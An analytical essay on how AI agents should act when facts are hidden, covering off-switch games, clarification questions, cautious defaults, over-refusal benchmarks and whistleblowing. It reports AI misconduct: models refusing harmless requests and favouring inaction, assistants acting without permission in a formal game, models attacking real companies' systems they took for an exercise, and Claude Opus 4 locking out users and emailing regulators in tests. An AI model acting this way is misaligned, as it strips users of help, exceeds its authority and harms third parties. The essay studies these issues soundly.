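The model also requires a value for *p*, and an agent looking at a file listing may have no good basis for one. Some theorists distinguish *risk*, where the probabilities are known, from *ambiguity*, where they are not. Baron (2017) argues in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory* that moral theory doesn't need this distinction, because a probability is a person's degree of belief and an agent can therefore always use its own best estimate.

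That gives the agent an estimate, but not necessarily a good one, so the agent should check whether its decision depends on the exact figure. If it can say only that *p* is somewhere between 2% and 30%, deleting has an expected loss between 2 and 30, and leaving the files has one between 3.5 and 4.9. Asking has an expected loss of 1 across the whole range, so an agent with a reliable person to ask doesn't need a more exact figure. If there is no such person, the agent needs a better estimate, because deleting is better than leaving the files at 2% and much worse at 30%.

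Very large losses are hard to weigh when their probability is tiny. One misuser in a million was enough to rule out sharing the procedure for making a virus more contagious, and that seems right. But an agent can seldom exclude every remote disaster, and if each one counted this heavily, remote disasters would decide nearly every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories with constraints face this problem, as do theories that consider only consequences.

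### Assistance games

So far the agent has known how good or bad each outcome would be. It doesn't know this in an *assistance game*, which Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) describe in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* as a model where a human and an AI assistant share a goal that only the human knows. The assistant has to learn the goal while it helps, for instance by asking questions or watching the human.

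The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a simple example. An assistant can take an action, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether it goes ahead. Call the value of the action *u*, and let switching off be worth 0. The human knows *u* and the assistant doesn't. A rational human allows the action only when *u* is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(*u*, 0), and

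E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0)

The right-hand side is the value of the best choice the assistant can make alone. In the folder example, deleting the files instead of leaving them is worth +5 if they are the user's and −100 if they are not. On average, acting alone is worth −5.5, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 4.5, which is again the value of information. The assistant therefore has no reason to resist the off switch, and its uncertainty gives it a reason to defer.

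This result assumes that the human knows everything the assistant knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and show that an assistant with exactly the human's goal may then do better by sometimes acting without permission.

In their example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. The two can't tell each other what they know. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

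| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. On version 1.0, the human faces an even chance of +3 or −5, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she faces an even chance of −1 or +5, so she agrees. The average over the four equally likely situations is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

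Suppose instead that the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does as well. The assistant gains by acting alone because the human, who can't see the code, would have refused legacy code on version 1.0, the version it was written for.

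The assistant doesn't need to be especially good at reading code for this to work. If it mistook one type for the other a third of the time, the average would still be about 1.08. The strategy depends much more on the assistant sharing the human's goal, and a designer who doubts that it does might accept a lower average to get an assistant that always waits.

Enough communication removes the conflict. If the assistant could report which type of code it had, the human could make every decision correctly, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant can always defer without loss if it can tell the human everything it has observed. A request for approval should therefore include what the agent has found, such as the names and last editors of the files.

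More information or communication never lowers the best average result that the human and the assistant can achieve together. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which the best strategy had the assistant defer less often when the human was given more information, the assistant was given less, or the two could exchange a limited message. Emmons and colleagues found a related problem, in which an assistant that shares the human's goal can do best by taking an action that hides some information from the human, because the choice of action tells the human something more important.

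These are theorems about small, idealized games. In Garber and colleagues' version, the human is perfectly rational, asking carries no penalty and there is only one decision. If asking carried a penalty of more than 4.5 in the folder example, the agent would do better to leave the files alone without asking.

The games also include only one human, the user. If the user doesn't know whose files are in the folder, deferring to the user can't reveal the owner, and the colleague can't act in the game. The colleague's loss counts only as much as the user cares about it.

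## Asking the people who know

An agent about to clear a shared folder may be able to find out whose files are in it by sending one message. It first has to notice that ownership matters and that the file listing doesn't settle it. Next, it has to choose a question whose answer could change what it does, such as "Does anyone else keep files here?" rather than "Would you like a summary afterward?" Then it has to send the question and wait for the reply before deleting anything. A system can be good at one of these steps and bad at the others.

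### Noticing that a fact is missing

Kilov and colleagues asked six models and a group of lay people what other information might matter in each moral scenario. In their first experiment, which used 12 published scenarios, judges rated four of the models significantly better than the lay people at this, but the differences were small. On a log-odds scale where the lay people score 0, DeepSeek V3 scored 0.22, Llama 3.3 scored 0.20, GPT-4o scored 0.17 and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.16. A score of 0.22 means a judge would prefer the model's answer to the lay person's about 55% of the time.

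In the second experiment, which included irrelevant details, only Gemini 1.5 Flash still did better than the lay people. Professional philosophers did no better than the lay people.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The test was also easier than real work in one respect, because the researchers asked the models outright what else might be relevant, a hint that an office agent doesn't get.

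Models seem to detect contradictions more easily than missing information. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) reports that models dealt far better with tasks whose constraints conflicted than with tasks that left out something necessary. This makes sense, since a missing fact, unlike a contradiction, may leave no sign in the text. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate phones, found that the agents' main weakness was often failing to recognize when they needed to ask. The questions they did ask were nearly always specific and easy to answer.

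### Rewarding questions that could change the verdict

An early attempt to teach a model which moral questions to ask came from Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ClarifyDelphi*. They built on Delphi, a model that judges short descriptions of acts as bad, OK or good. Delphi approves of offering someone a cup of coffee, but the verdict should change if that someone is a toddler. The training worked as follows:

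1. Crowdworkers read 6,425 short situations and wrote questions they would ask a colleague who wanted advice, five for each situation. The researchers trained a model to write similar questions.
2. They trained another model to imagine two answers to each question, one that supports the usual verdict and one that weakens it.
3. A further model merged each answer with the original situation, producing descriptions such as "offering a cup of coffee to a toddler".
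4. Delphi estimated how likely each new description was to be bad, OK or good.
5. The question writer received a larger reward the more these two sets of probabilities differed. Reinforcement learning then made it more likely to write questions that earned high rewards.

The reward is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, *P*₁ and *P*₂:

*r* = ½ KL(*P*₁ ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*P*₂ ‖ *M*)

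*M* is the average of *P*₁ and *P*₂, and KL(*P* ‖ *M*) is the sum of *P* × log(*P*/*M*) over the three verdicts. With base-2 logarithms, the reward is 0 if the answers make no difference and 1 if they lead to completely different verdicts. Here are some invented probabilities for the coffee example:

| Question | Imagined answer | Bad | OK | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who did you offer it to? | A colleague | 5% | 15% | 80% |
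| | A toddler | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| When did you offer it? | In the morning | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| | In the evening | 10% | 20% | 70% |

Asking who received the coffee earns a reward of about 0.60, and asking when earns about 0.01.

Pyatkin and colleagues then asked people to judge questions about 500 new situations by whether they could think of one answer that would support their own verdict and another that would reverse it. ClarifyDelphi scored 0.44 on this test, compared with 0.30 to 0.35 for four other methods. Asking a "why" question every time scored 0.37, which suggests that moral verdicts often depend on someone's reasons.

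The reward counts both imagined answers equally, however unlikely one of them is, which is a weakness when deciding when to ask. Hardly anyone who mentions offering coffee has offered it to a toddler, so asking who received it would usually waste the user's time. ClarifyDelphi also generates a question for every situation, because its training gives it no option to skip this. It inherits Delphi's mistakes too, including inconsistent judgments and limited knowledge of cultures outside the United States.

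### Asking only when the answer is worth it

Later systems can decide not to ask. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer service agent. *Information gain* is how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty, in this case about what the customer wants. The researchers knew each simulated customer's real goal, so they could reward a question according to how much its answer raised the probability the model gave to that goal. The reward for not asking was zero, and the reward for a distracting question could be negative, so the model learned to ask only when it expected to gain something.

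This helper raised the average success rate of five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%, asking 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without the training asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate. The agents were fairly weak by current standards, but the comparison shows that extra questions can do harm.

The question with the highest information gain can still be the wrong one to ask. Suppose the files in the folder could come from any of eight equally likely projects. Asking which project they belong to removes three bits of uncertainty. If there is a 10% chance that the files are a colleague's, asking who owns them removes only about half a bit. A system that maximized information gain would ask about the project, even though only the owner's identity affects whether it should delete the files.

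*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a method that avoids this by estimating how much an answer would improve the agent's next action. REVOIR lists several things the user might mean and simulates how the user would answer each candidate question. It then compares the best action after each answer with the best action now. The agent asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking, the same comparison as in the folder calculation.

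In a simulated kitchen, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' unstated preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44%, though it asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. In a separate test with ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked less when users could easily correct a wrong answer. Asking less is sensible for a factual question but not before deleting someone's only copies, because the correction would come too late.

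All of these methods treat a question as a way to learn something, but some questions also change what is permissible. If the agent asks the colleague "May I delete these?", her yes may itself give permission, at least on accounts of consent that require communication. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) allows for this in its model by tracking authorization separately from belief. An answer has no information value if it changes neither authorization nor belief, nor the value of any later action. Only a verified act of giving or withdrawing consent can change the record of consent, so an agent can't gain permission by becoming more confident.

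### Recognizing ambiguity and answering anyway

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether models that can recognize an ambiguous question ask for clarification. They gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, GPT-4o correctly labeled 80.3% of the ambiguous ones. When asked only to answer them, it requested clarification 0.5% of the time. No model asked about more than 4.9% of the ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made most models ask even less often.

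The gap is real but probably smaller than it appears from these figures. GPT-4o also labeled about 62% of the clear questions as ambiguous, so it was partly just inclined to say "ambiguous" when someone raised the possibility. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but it asked slightly more on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. The models are now well out of date, and a wrong guess about an actress does little harm. Su and Cardie suggest that rewarding models for answers that raters find helpful teaches them to hide their doubts, but they did not test this.

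Thinking longer doesn't necessarily help a model get the facts it is missing. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased. The models seemed to spend the extra effort on writing a better answer to the question they assumed they had been asked.

Newer agents still settle open questions without asking. In one task from *EA-Bench* (2026), the number of camping pads to buy depended on whether to count some that Sam had promised to bring. GPT-5.5 decided not to count them, ordered four pads and mentioned the assumption in its reply. *AgentHabit* (2026) distinguishes agents that ask and wait, agents that go ahead while asking, and agents that go ahead and state their assumptions. Any of these may be fine for a draft email, but if the act is irreversible, only asking and waiting gives the other person a chance to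 prevent it.

An agent that is made to ask questions may still ask about the wrong thing. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models tasks from simulated users who sometimes left out requirements. The agents asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24% of the questions concerned something the user had omitted. When the researchers forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its average score on these users' requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%. Most of the lost points also came from requirements that the user had mentioned but the agent had handled badly, which no question would have fixed.

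### What an agent loses by never asking

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, prove a result about agents that serve the same user over many tasks. Call a task ambiguous if even the best possible guess would be wrong with probability at least ε. If a share γ of *T* tasks is ambiguous, an agent that never asks will on average make at least

ε × γ × *T*

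errors. With 1,000 tasks, of which 20% are ambiguous, and a best guess that is wrong at least 30% of the time, that comes to at least 60 errors. This is the bound from identical inputs, added up over many tasks. Experience with the user doesn't help on these tasks, because the definition of an ambiguous task already takes into account everything the agent has learned.

Asking can reduce the errors quickly. If each question has *m* possible answers that divide the remaining possibilities evenly, *k* questions reduce the chance of error on an ambiguous task to at most 1/*m*ᵏ. Five yes-or-no questions would reduce it to 1 in 32, or about 6 errors in the 200 ambiguous tasks. Real questions rarely divide the possibilities evenly, and the result also holds only if the user's preferences stay the same and the answers are true.

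A second result concerns mistakes an agent makes when it is confident. If Kate used to like Coke and now prefers coffee, an agent that remembers the Coke will bring it without asking, because it isn't uncertain about what she likes. Liang and colleagues show that an agent needs corrections after the fact to handle such changes, and that with them it makes about one mistake per change. One unwanted Coke is harmless, but a care robot that is confident a patient still consents because she did yesterday may learn that she has changed her mind only when it is already touching her. For acts like this, an agent has reason to ask even when it is confident.

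### When people have a reason to lie

An answer is useful only if it would have changed had the facts been different. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out when answers depend on the facts in a model where one person knows a fact and another decides what to do. Economists call messages in such a model *cheap talk*, because the sender can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it.

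Suppose a model asks users how experienced they are at electrical repairs so it can give instructions at the right level. Experience is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If users want instructions that match their real level, they can state it, and the model can believe them.

Now suppose everyone wants instructions pitched 0.1 above their real level. If the model believed what they said, everyone would overstate their level by 0.1. If it learned to subtract 0.1, they would overstate it by more. The model therefore can't rely on exact answers, but it can still rely on rough ones. Users below 0.3 say "beginner" and get instructions pitched at 0.15, the average for that group. The rest say "experienced" and get 0.65. Someone at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so nobody gains by switching answers. If users wanted instructions pitched more than 0.25 above their level, even these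 two answers would carry no information.

The question about household chemicals is an extreme case because the parent and the poisoner both want a full answer and will both state whatever purpose gets them one. The same model can safely ask a user whether she wants metric or imperial units, since lying would hurt only her.

The folder case falls in between, because the user may or may not have a reason to lie. A user who would hate to delete a colleague's work has good reason to answer truthfully, but one who is tired of the colleague's clutter might say that all the files are his. The colleague is a better person to ask, because she knows more and usually has little to gain by claiming old files that aren't hers.

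Crawford and Sobel's model assumes that people lie whenever it benefits them. But many people dislike lying, and someone who works in the same office may expect to get caught, so answers are often more informative than the model predicts. This is less reassuring about a would-be poisoner, because a dislike of lying is unlikely to stop them.

### Signals that are hard to fake

If a claim is too easy to fake, an agent can ask for something that is harder for a liar to provide. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed how a costly signal can separate two kinds of people. Such a signal works if honest people gain more from sending it than they give up, while dishonest people would lose by sending it.

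A signal of honest intent has to be harder for a criminal to give than for an honest user. A high price alone doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose access to a model that helps with security work is worth $500 to a volunteer who maintains free software and $5,000 to a criminal. A $600 fee would drive away the volunteer and keep the criminal. Proof of employment can meet the requirement, because a hospital's security engineer can easily show who employs her, whereas a criminal would have to forge or steal an identity and risk leaving evidence for the police.

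In February 2026, OpenAI announced a program of this kind called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals could verify their identity, and companies could apply for whole teams, to get easier access to OpenAI's models for defensive security work.

Suppose 9,900 defenders and 100 attackers apply, and 80% of the defenders and 2% of the attackers pass the checks. The program then admits 7,920 defenders and 2 attackers. The share of attackers falls from 1 in 100 applicants to about 1 in 4,000 people admitted, but the program also turns away 1,980 defenders.

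Those defenders would differ systematically from the ones who pass verification. Someone with an employer, a passport and a public record of security work can pass easily. A student, a hobbyist who maintains a widely used program, or a researcher in a country the company doesn't serve may not be able to. Others, such as a dissident investigating spyware on her own phone, could pass but have good reasons not to reveal their identity. Attackers can still exploit flaws in these people's software to harm them or others who rely on it.

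A verified identity is also only a proxy for intent. A real employee can misuse access, and a thief can take over a real employee's account. Verification helps after the fact, because the company can trace misuse and close the account. But it doesn't show that a target's owner agreed to an attack, so an agent may still need to ask for evidence of consent.

### When the user can't answer for someone else

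An honest user with verified credentials may still be the wrong person to ask, because he can't waive a colleague's rights. If the agent clearing the shared folder asks him "Shall I go ahead?" and he says yes, it knows what he wants but still lacks his colleague's consent.

The agent would do better to ask him about the facts, such as who else uses the folder. If he replies that the colleague has already agreed, his answer is evidence that she consented, as a signed consent form is for a doctor. How much the agent should rely on it depends on how likely he is to be mistaken or lying, and on what she would lose if his answer were false.

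The agent could contact the person concerned directly, but this can cause other problems. If it asks a woman whether a particular man may have her new address, she learns that he is looking for her. She may want to know that, but the agent could put her in danger if it names her to him while arranging the exchange. A message to a colleague about some old files might reveal a confidential plan to close her department.

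Sometimes no one can answer. The owner of the files may have died, a patient with advanced dementia may not understand the question, and a person in a photograph may be impossible to identify. In some of these cases, a relative or executor may have the authority to decide. In others, the agent has to act without an answer.

### When approval becomes a habit

Asking the right person stops working if that person no longer reads the questions. *Approval fatigue* is the tendency of people who get many similar requests to approve them automatically, like users of coding agents who click "Allow" by reflex.

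An agent can protect people better by asking less, provided it is reasonably good at picking out the risky actions. Suppose it takes 100 actions a day, two of which the user would reject. If it asks about all 100, the user might read only a fifth of the requests and catch an average of 0.4 bad actions a day. If it asks about only the 10 riskiest actions, the user might read 90% of the requests and catch an average of 0.9 bad actions a day, even if only one of the two is among those 10.

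The questions also compete with each other. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several tasks that share one person's attention. If an agent searches the records for a missing fact, the person has more attention left for questions that only a person can answer. The agent can also do other work while it waits for an answer, which makes asking early more attractive. An agent that asks for something already in its files, as one did in another *EA-Bench* task, wastes the person's attention.

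An automatic yes can be worse than no answer, because it leaves a record that looks like permission. If something goes wrong, the company that built the agent can point to the click and blame the user. Bolinger's condition that people must be able to avoid a signal without undue burden counts against treating that click as consent, because the user can avoid an automatic yes only by reading dozens of requests a day, most of them harmless.

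The form of the question may help. A person can click "Allow" without reading anything, but has to think at least briefly to answer "Whose files are these?" But someone who gets that question 30 times a day may start typing "mine" without looking.

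## Cautious defaults

An agent that has nobody to ask, or gets no answer, still has to decide what to do with the folder. Designers can set a *cautious default*, a fixed choice for when the hidden fact is unknown, meant to limit the worst outcome. For the folder, that means leaving the files alone. In other cases it is often harder to tell which choice is cautious, because people use the word to mean several different things.

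### A man who doesn't answer

Suppose a household robot finds Walter, who is 81 and lives alone, slumped in his armchair. He doesn't respond when it speaks to him. He may be asleep without his hearing aids, or he may have had a stroke. He may also have told his doctor that he never wants to go back to the hospital, and the robot wouldn't know.

| Kind of caution | What the robot does | How it can go wrong |
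|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Treats medical problems as outside its job and goes back to cleaning | Nobody finds out about the stroke |
| Preserving the present state | Touches nothing and keeps watching | Walter gets worse |
| Doing the reversible thing | Calls an ambulance, which it can cancel | The crew breaks down the door and wakes him |
| Doing part of the task | Starts lowering him to the floor, then stops because it is unsure | He slides out of the chair and hits his head |
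| Handing the matter to a person | Calls his daughter and waits | She is on a plane |

Leaving the room as it is doesn't keep Walter's condition from changing. Saver (2006) estimated in *Time Is Brain—Quantified* that a typical large stroke destroys 1.9 million neurons for every minute it goes untreated. The effects of waiting are therefore irreversible, even though the robot hasn't done anything. Stopping partway can also be worse than finishing or never starting. Askell and Carlsmith compare this to surgery, where a surgeon with doubts should decline the operation rather than abandon it halfway through.

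Whether it is cautious to hand the decision to a person depends on how long they take to reply. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Walter is having an emergency, and an unnecessary ambulance is as bad as two minutes of delay in a real one. Calling the ambulance immediately has an expected loss equivalent to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 minutes of delay. Waiting *t* minutes for his daughter, who would know what to do, has an expected loss of 0.2 × *t*, so waiting is better only if she replies in less than eight minutes.

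In first aid, the cautious default for a similar problem is to act. The American Heart Association's 2020 guidelines recommend that bystanders start CPR on anyone they presume to be in cardiac arrest, because CPR is unlikely to do much harm to someone who isn't. The same aim of limiting the worst outcome favors both calling for Walter and leaving the files alone, so caution can't simply mean doing less.

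### Guerrero's argument

Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, defends caution for people who are unsure whether a living thing matters morally. Applied to a cook who is about to boil a live lobster, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The cook doesn't know whether the lobster has significant moral status, and she knows that she doesn't know.
2. If it does, killing it for dinner would be seriously wrong.
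3. She doesn't believe that anything of substantial moral importance compels her to kill it.
4. Someone who knowingly risks a serious wrong without a weighty reason is to blame for doing so.
5. The cook is therefore to blame if she kills the lobster.

The fourth premise is the controversial one. Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen had argued that people who act from ignorance are to blame only if the ignorance is their own fault. The cook may have read everything available about lobsters and still be unsure. Guerrero thinks the cook can be to blame anyway, because she knows she is ignorant and could take that into account.

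The cook's doubt is partly moral, since she may not know what would give an animal moral status. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, argues that moral doubt doesn't call for the same caution as factual doubt. He thinks a good person cares about people and animals, not about avoiding wrongdoing as such. Even if he is right, the argument for caution still applies to hidden facts. A hunter shouldn't shoot at a moving bush without knowing whether a deer or a person is behind it.

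The folder case fits all the premises if we replace killing with deletion. The agent can leave the files alone, and the user's dislike of clutter isn't a weighty reason to risk destroying a colleague's work. But the first premise requires the agent to recognize its own ignorance. Claude Opus 4.7 assumed that a real company had agreed to take part in a security exercise, so a rule with that requirement would not have stopped it.

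If the robot leaves Walter alone, he may die, so it has a strong reason to intervene. It takes a serious risk whatever it does, so the argument doesn't support inaction in his case.

### Paralysis and omissions

If knowledge requires certainty, the first premise is almost always true. A driver, for example, can't be certain that no child will run into the road. A defender of Guerrero can reply that people know many things despite remote possibilities of error, and that a driver on a clear, empty road knows enough. When it is less clear whether someone knows enough, the loss thresholds in the folder example are more useful than a general instruction to be careful.

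*The Paralysis Argument* (Mogensen and MacAskill, 2021) describes a deeper version of the problem. Driving to a shop slightly delays other people, which can change when couples conceive and therefore who is born. Some of those people will kill someone, and others will save someone. Suppose these effects roughly balance, but causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. The trip then looks impermissible, as does nearly everything else anyone does.

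Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion. One could avoid it by giving extra weight only to harms that the agent could foresee, or only to harms that don't depend on other people's later choices. The second restriction would be too permissive for a model that answers strangers, because a poisoner's later choice is what makes some answers dangerous. Foreseeability seems the better test, and some limit is needed because a model that counted every conceivable misuse against an answer could hardly answer anyone.

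The other objection to caution is that omissions can be wrong too. Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, imagines two men who each want a young cousin dead so they can inherit money. One drowns his cousin in the bath. The other comes in to do the same, sees his cousin slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thinks they behave equally badly.

Most people think causing a death is often worse than allowing one. In Philippa Foot's example, a driver hurrying to save five people from drowning may leave one other person to drown but may not run over someone lying in the road. But an omission may be less serious than the matching act and still be serious, so a default that gives omissions no moral weight is mistaken.

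*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how models and a representative sample of Americans responded to moral dilemmas. The models strongly preferred inaction, and chose it more often than the people did. Most were also biased toward answering "no", so their advice could reverse with the wording of a question. This bias isn't caution, because a doctor might get "no" to both "Should I continue the treatment?" and "Should I stop it?", and those answers recommend opposite acts.

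The researchers compared versions of a model before and after training and concluded that the biases probably came from turning it into a chatbot. They tested models from 2024, so the size of the effect may differ now.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic announced its current constitution in January 2026, in *Claude's new constitution*. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI introduced the newest version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Neither company's models follow its document perfectly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports OpenAI's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

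Both companies want their models to give people the benefit of the doubt in ordinary cases. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, or what safeguards exist elsewhere. In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business.

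Askell and Carlsmith extend similar trust to businesses that give instructions without reasons. An airline might tell the model not to discuss the weather, and a new employee would assume the instruction had a sensible purpose, such as to avoid appearing to predict delays. An instruction gets less benefit of the doubt the more harm it could do.

Askell and Carlsmith reject "refuse-if-in-doubt" caution, because people lose something when a model is unhelpful. They also worry that training a model to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't serve the person, may teach it that it is the kind of entity that puts protecting itself first. That habit could spread to other situations. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic also has a commercial reason to dislike refusals. Askell and Carlsmith say openly that Claude is central to the company's commercial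 success.

They prefer judgment to fixed rules in most cases. They favor firm rules when errors would do serious harm, when a model's judgment may be unreliable, or when flexibility would reward manipulation. The last reason matters most for hidden facts, because people can easily invent a purpose.

The two companies mostly agree on irreversible actions. Askell and Carlsmith want a model on a long task to keep working where it can, for instance by making its choices easy to undo, and to pause for confirmation just before doing something destructive. In March, OpenAI described guidance that balances minimizing irreversible actions and avoiding bad surprises against finishing the task quickly and well.

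Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the October revision changed the guidance on controlling side effects from a "root" principle, which nobody could override, to a "user" principle, which a user can explicitly override. He regrets the change but reports a view that it makes little practical difference. The change seems reasonable when the user is the only person at risk, but it leaves a colleague whose files are in the folder with less protection.

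The revision also added a default for a fact the model cannot observe, which is whether its side effects are real. The model should treat them as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task is described as a simulation. This default is meant to prevent mistakes like the one Claude Mythos 5 made when it decided that other companies' systems were part of an exercise. If the side effects turn out not to be real, the model has been needlessly careful with a pretend company, which is a much smaller error than attacking a real one.

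OpenAI's documents also show why inaction can look safer than it is. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to do nothing when two root principles conflict, and described those principles as mostly prohibitions. Doing nothing always satisfies pure prohibitions, but if there is also a duty to help someone like Walter, it can break that duty.

Too much caution can also override the user's own choices. Under the new Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, a model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

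### How often models refuse harmless requests

Researchers call refusing harmless requests *over-refusal*. To measure it, they usually write requests that sound dangerous but aren't, such as asking how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program).

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) did this on a large scale. A language model rewrote harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded suspicious, and other models voted on whether the results were harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones. The researchers added 600 truly harmful prompts as a check and tested 32 models, which are now old. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 means identical rankings.

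*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models, including reasoning models, and found that over-refusal persisted. It also introduced 16,000 suspicious-sounding requests in 44 categories, with answers that explain why each request is safe in context. Models trained on these examples refused far fewer harmless requests without becoming less safe overall.

People often ask alarming health questions for good reasons. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (2026) tested 30 models on 31,920 harmless health prompts, and some safety-focused models refused up to 80% of the hardest ones. GPT-5 and other large models refused more than some smaller ones, so general ability had not solved the problem. Models specialized for medicine often gave unsafe answers instead. These rates depend on how hard the researchers made the prompts, so they don't show how often ordinary users get a needless refusal.

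A developer can reduce refusals by making a model better at recognizing harmless requests or by making it more lenient. The correlation in OR-Bench suggests that many older models differed mainly in leniency. *FalseReject* shows that better recognition is possible, and OpenAI's safe-completions improved helpfulness without an overall loss of safety. Newer models can therefore refuse fewer harmless requests without answering more harmful ones.

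But these benchmarks mostly use prompts that a careful reader can tell are harmless. When the deciding fact is hidden, careful reading can't settle the question. Suppose 1,000 people send the same ambiguous message, and 990 of them are honest. If a model that used to refuse everyone now gives half of them the same full answer, it helps 495 honest people and 5 dishonest ones on average. Reading the message more carefully can't improve that ratio, though a safer answer could reduce what the dishonest people gain. A low over-refusal score is therefore weak evidence about how well a model handles hidden intent.

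### An agent that finds what looks like fraud

Suppose an agent is reconciling a company's accounts and finds large monthly payments to a firm owned by the finance director's husband. The firm has no website, and the only description on the invoices is "consulting". This could be theft, an arrangement the board approved years ago, or something auditors are already investigating. The agent could ignore the payments, raise them with someone at the company, refuse to continue, or write to the police.

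The case against AI agents writing to the police is mostly that they could be wrong. Suppose agents review the accounts of a million companies, of which 1,000 are committing fraud. The agents correctly flag 90% of the frauds and wrongly flag 1% of the honest companies. They flag 900 guilty companies and 9,990 innocent ones, so about 92% of the flags are false. Asking each flagged company's audit committee a question would take the innocent companies a few minutes, whereas reporting each company to the police could put thousands of innocent people under investigation.

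A person who reports fraud also has protections and duties that an AI system lacks. Police can interview an employee about what she saw, and the law may punish her for a malicious accusation. An AI agent has no reputation or job to lose if it reports planted evidence.

Anthropic's rule follows this reasoning. Askell and Carlsmith accept that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could be right in principle once a model has exhausted its other options. For now, they want Claude to basically rule it out, because its judgment isn't good enough, mistakes would be serious, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude can raise concerns, ask for further authorization or decline to continue, and it can use a reporting channel that a principal with the authority to do so has approved. They admit that ruling out unauthorized reporting can depart from what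 an exemplary professional would do. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI likewise told its models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, and gave whistleblowing as an example.

The opposing case starts with the fraud's victims, who are third parties. A rule that the agent must take every concern to a principal gives them little protection when the principal is the thief. If the agent takes its question to the finance director, she learns that someone has noticed the fraud and can destroy the evidence. If the agent declines to continue, it avoids helping her but does nothing for the people she has already robbed. A human bookkeeper who knew of a serious fraud and told only the person committing it would deserve criticism.

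Richard De George's conditions for human whistleblowers help show where the disagreement lies. He thinks an employee may report outside the company when the harm is serious and she has told a superior and exhausted the internal channels. She is obligated to report only if she also has evidence that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that going public will prevent the harm. The agent with the invoices fails the evidence condition, because an impartial observer would want to hear the company's explanation. An agent might meet all the conditions if it had found a written plan to sell contaminated medicine and every manager had ignored its warnings.

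A flat ban gives the wrong result in that second case. It may still be the better policy while models can't reliably tell the two cases apart. Its worst results would be less common if companies gave agents a way to contact someone other than the person who assigned the task. The audit committee, for example, can check the board's records and has no reason to protect the finance director.

### When models have reported their users

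Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 brought this behavior to public attention. In tests, the model sometimes locked users out of systems or wrote to journalists and the authorities when it had access to email and other tools, saw evidence of serious wrongdoing and had instructions such as "take initiative". In one case, it emailed regulators about apparently falsified drug trials. The developer Theo Browne then built SnitchBench, which used a similar story, and found that other companies' models also contacted the authorities.

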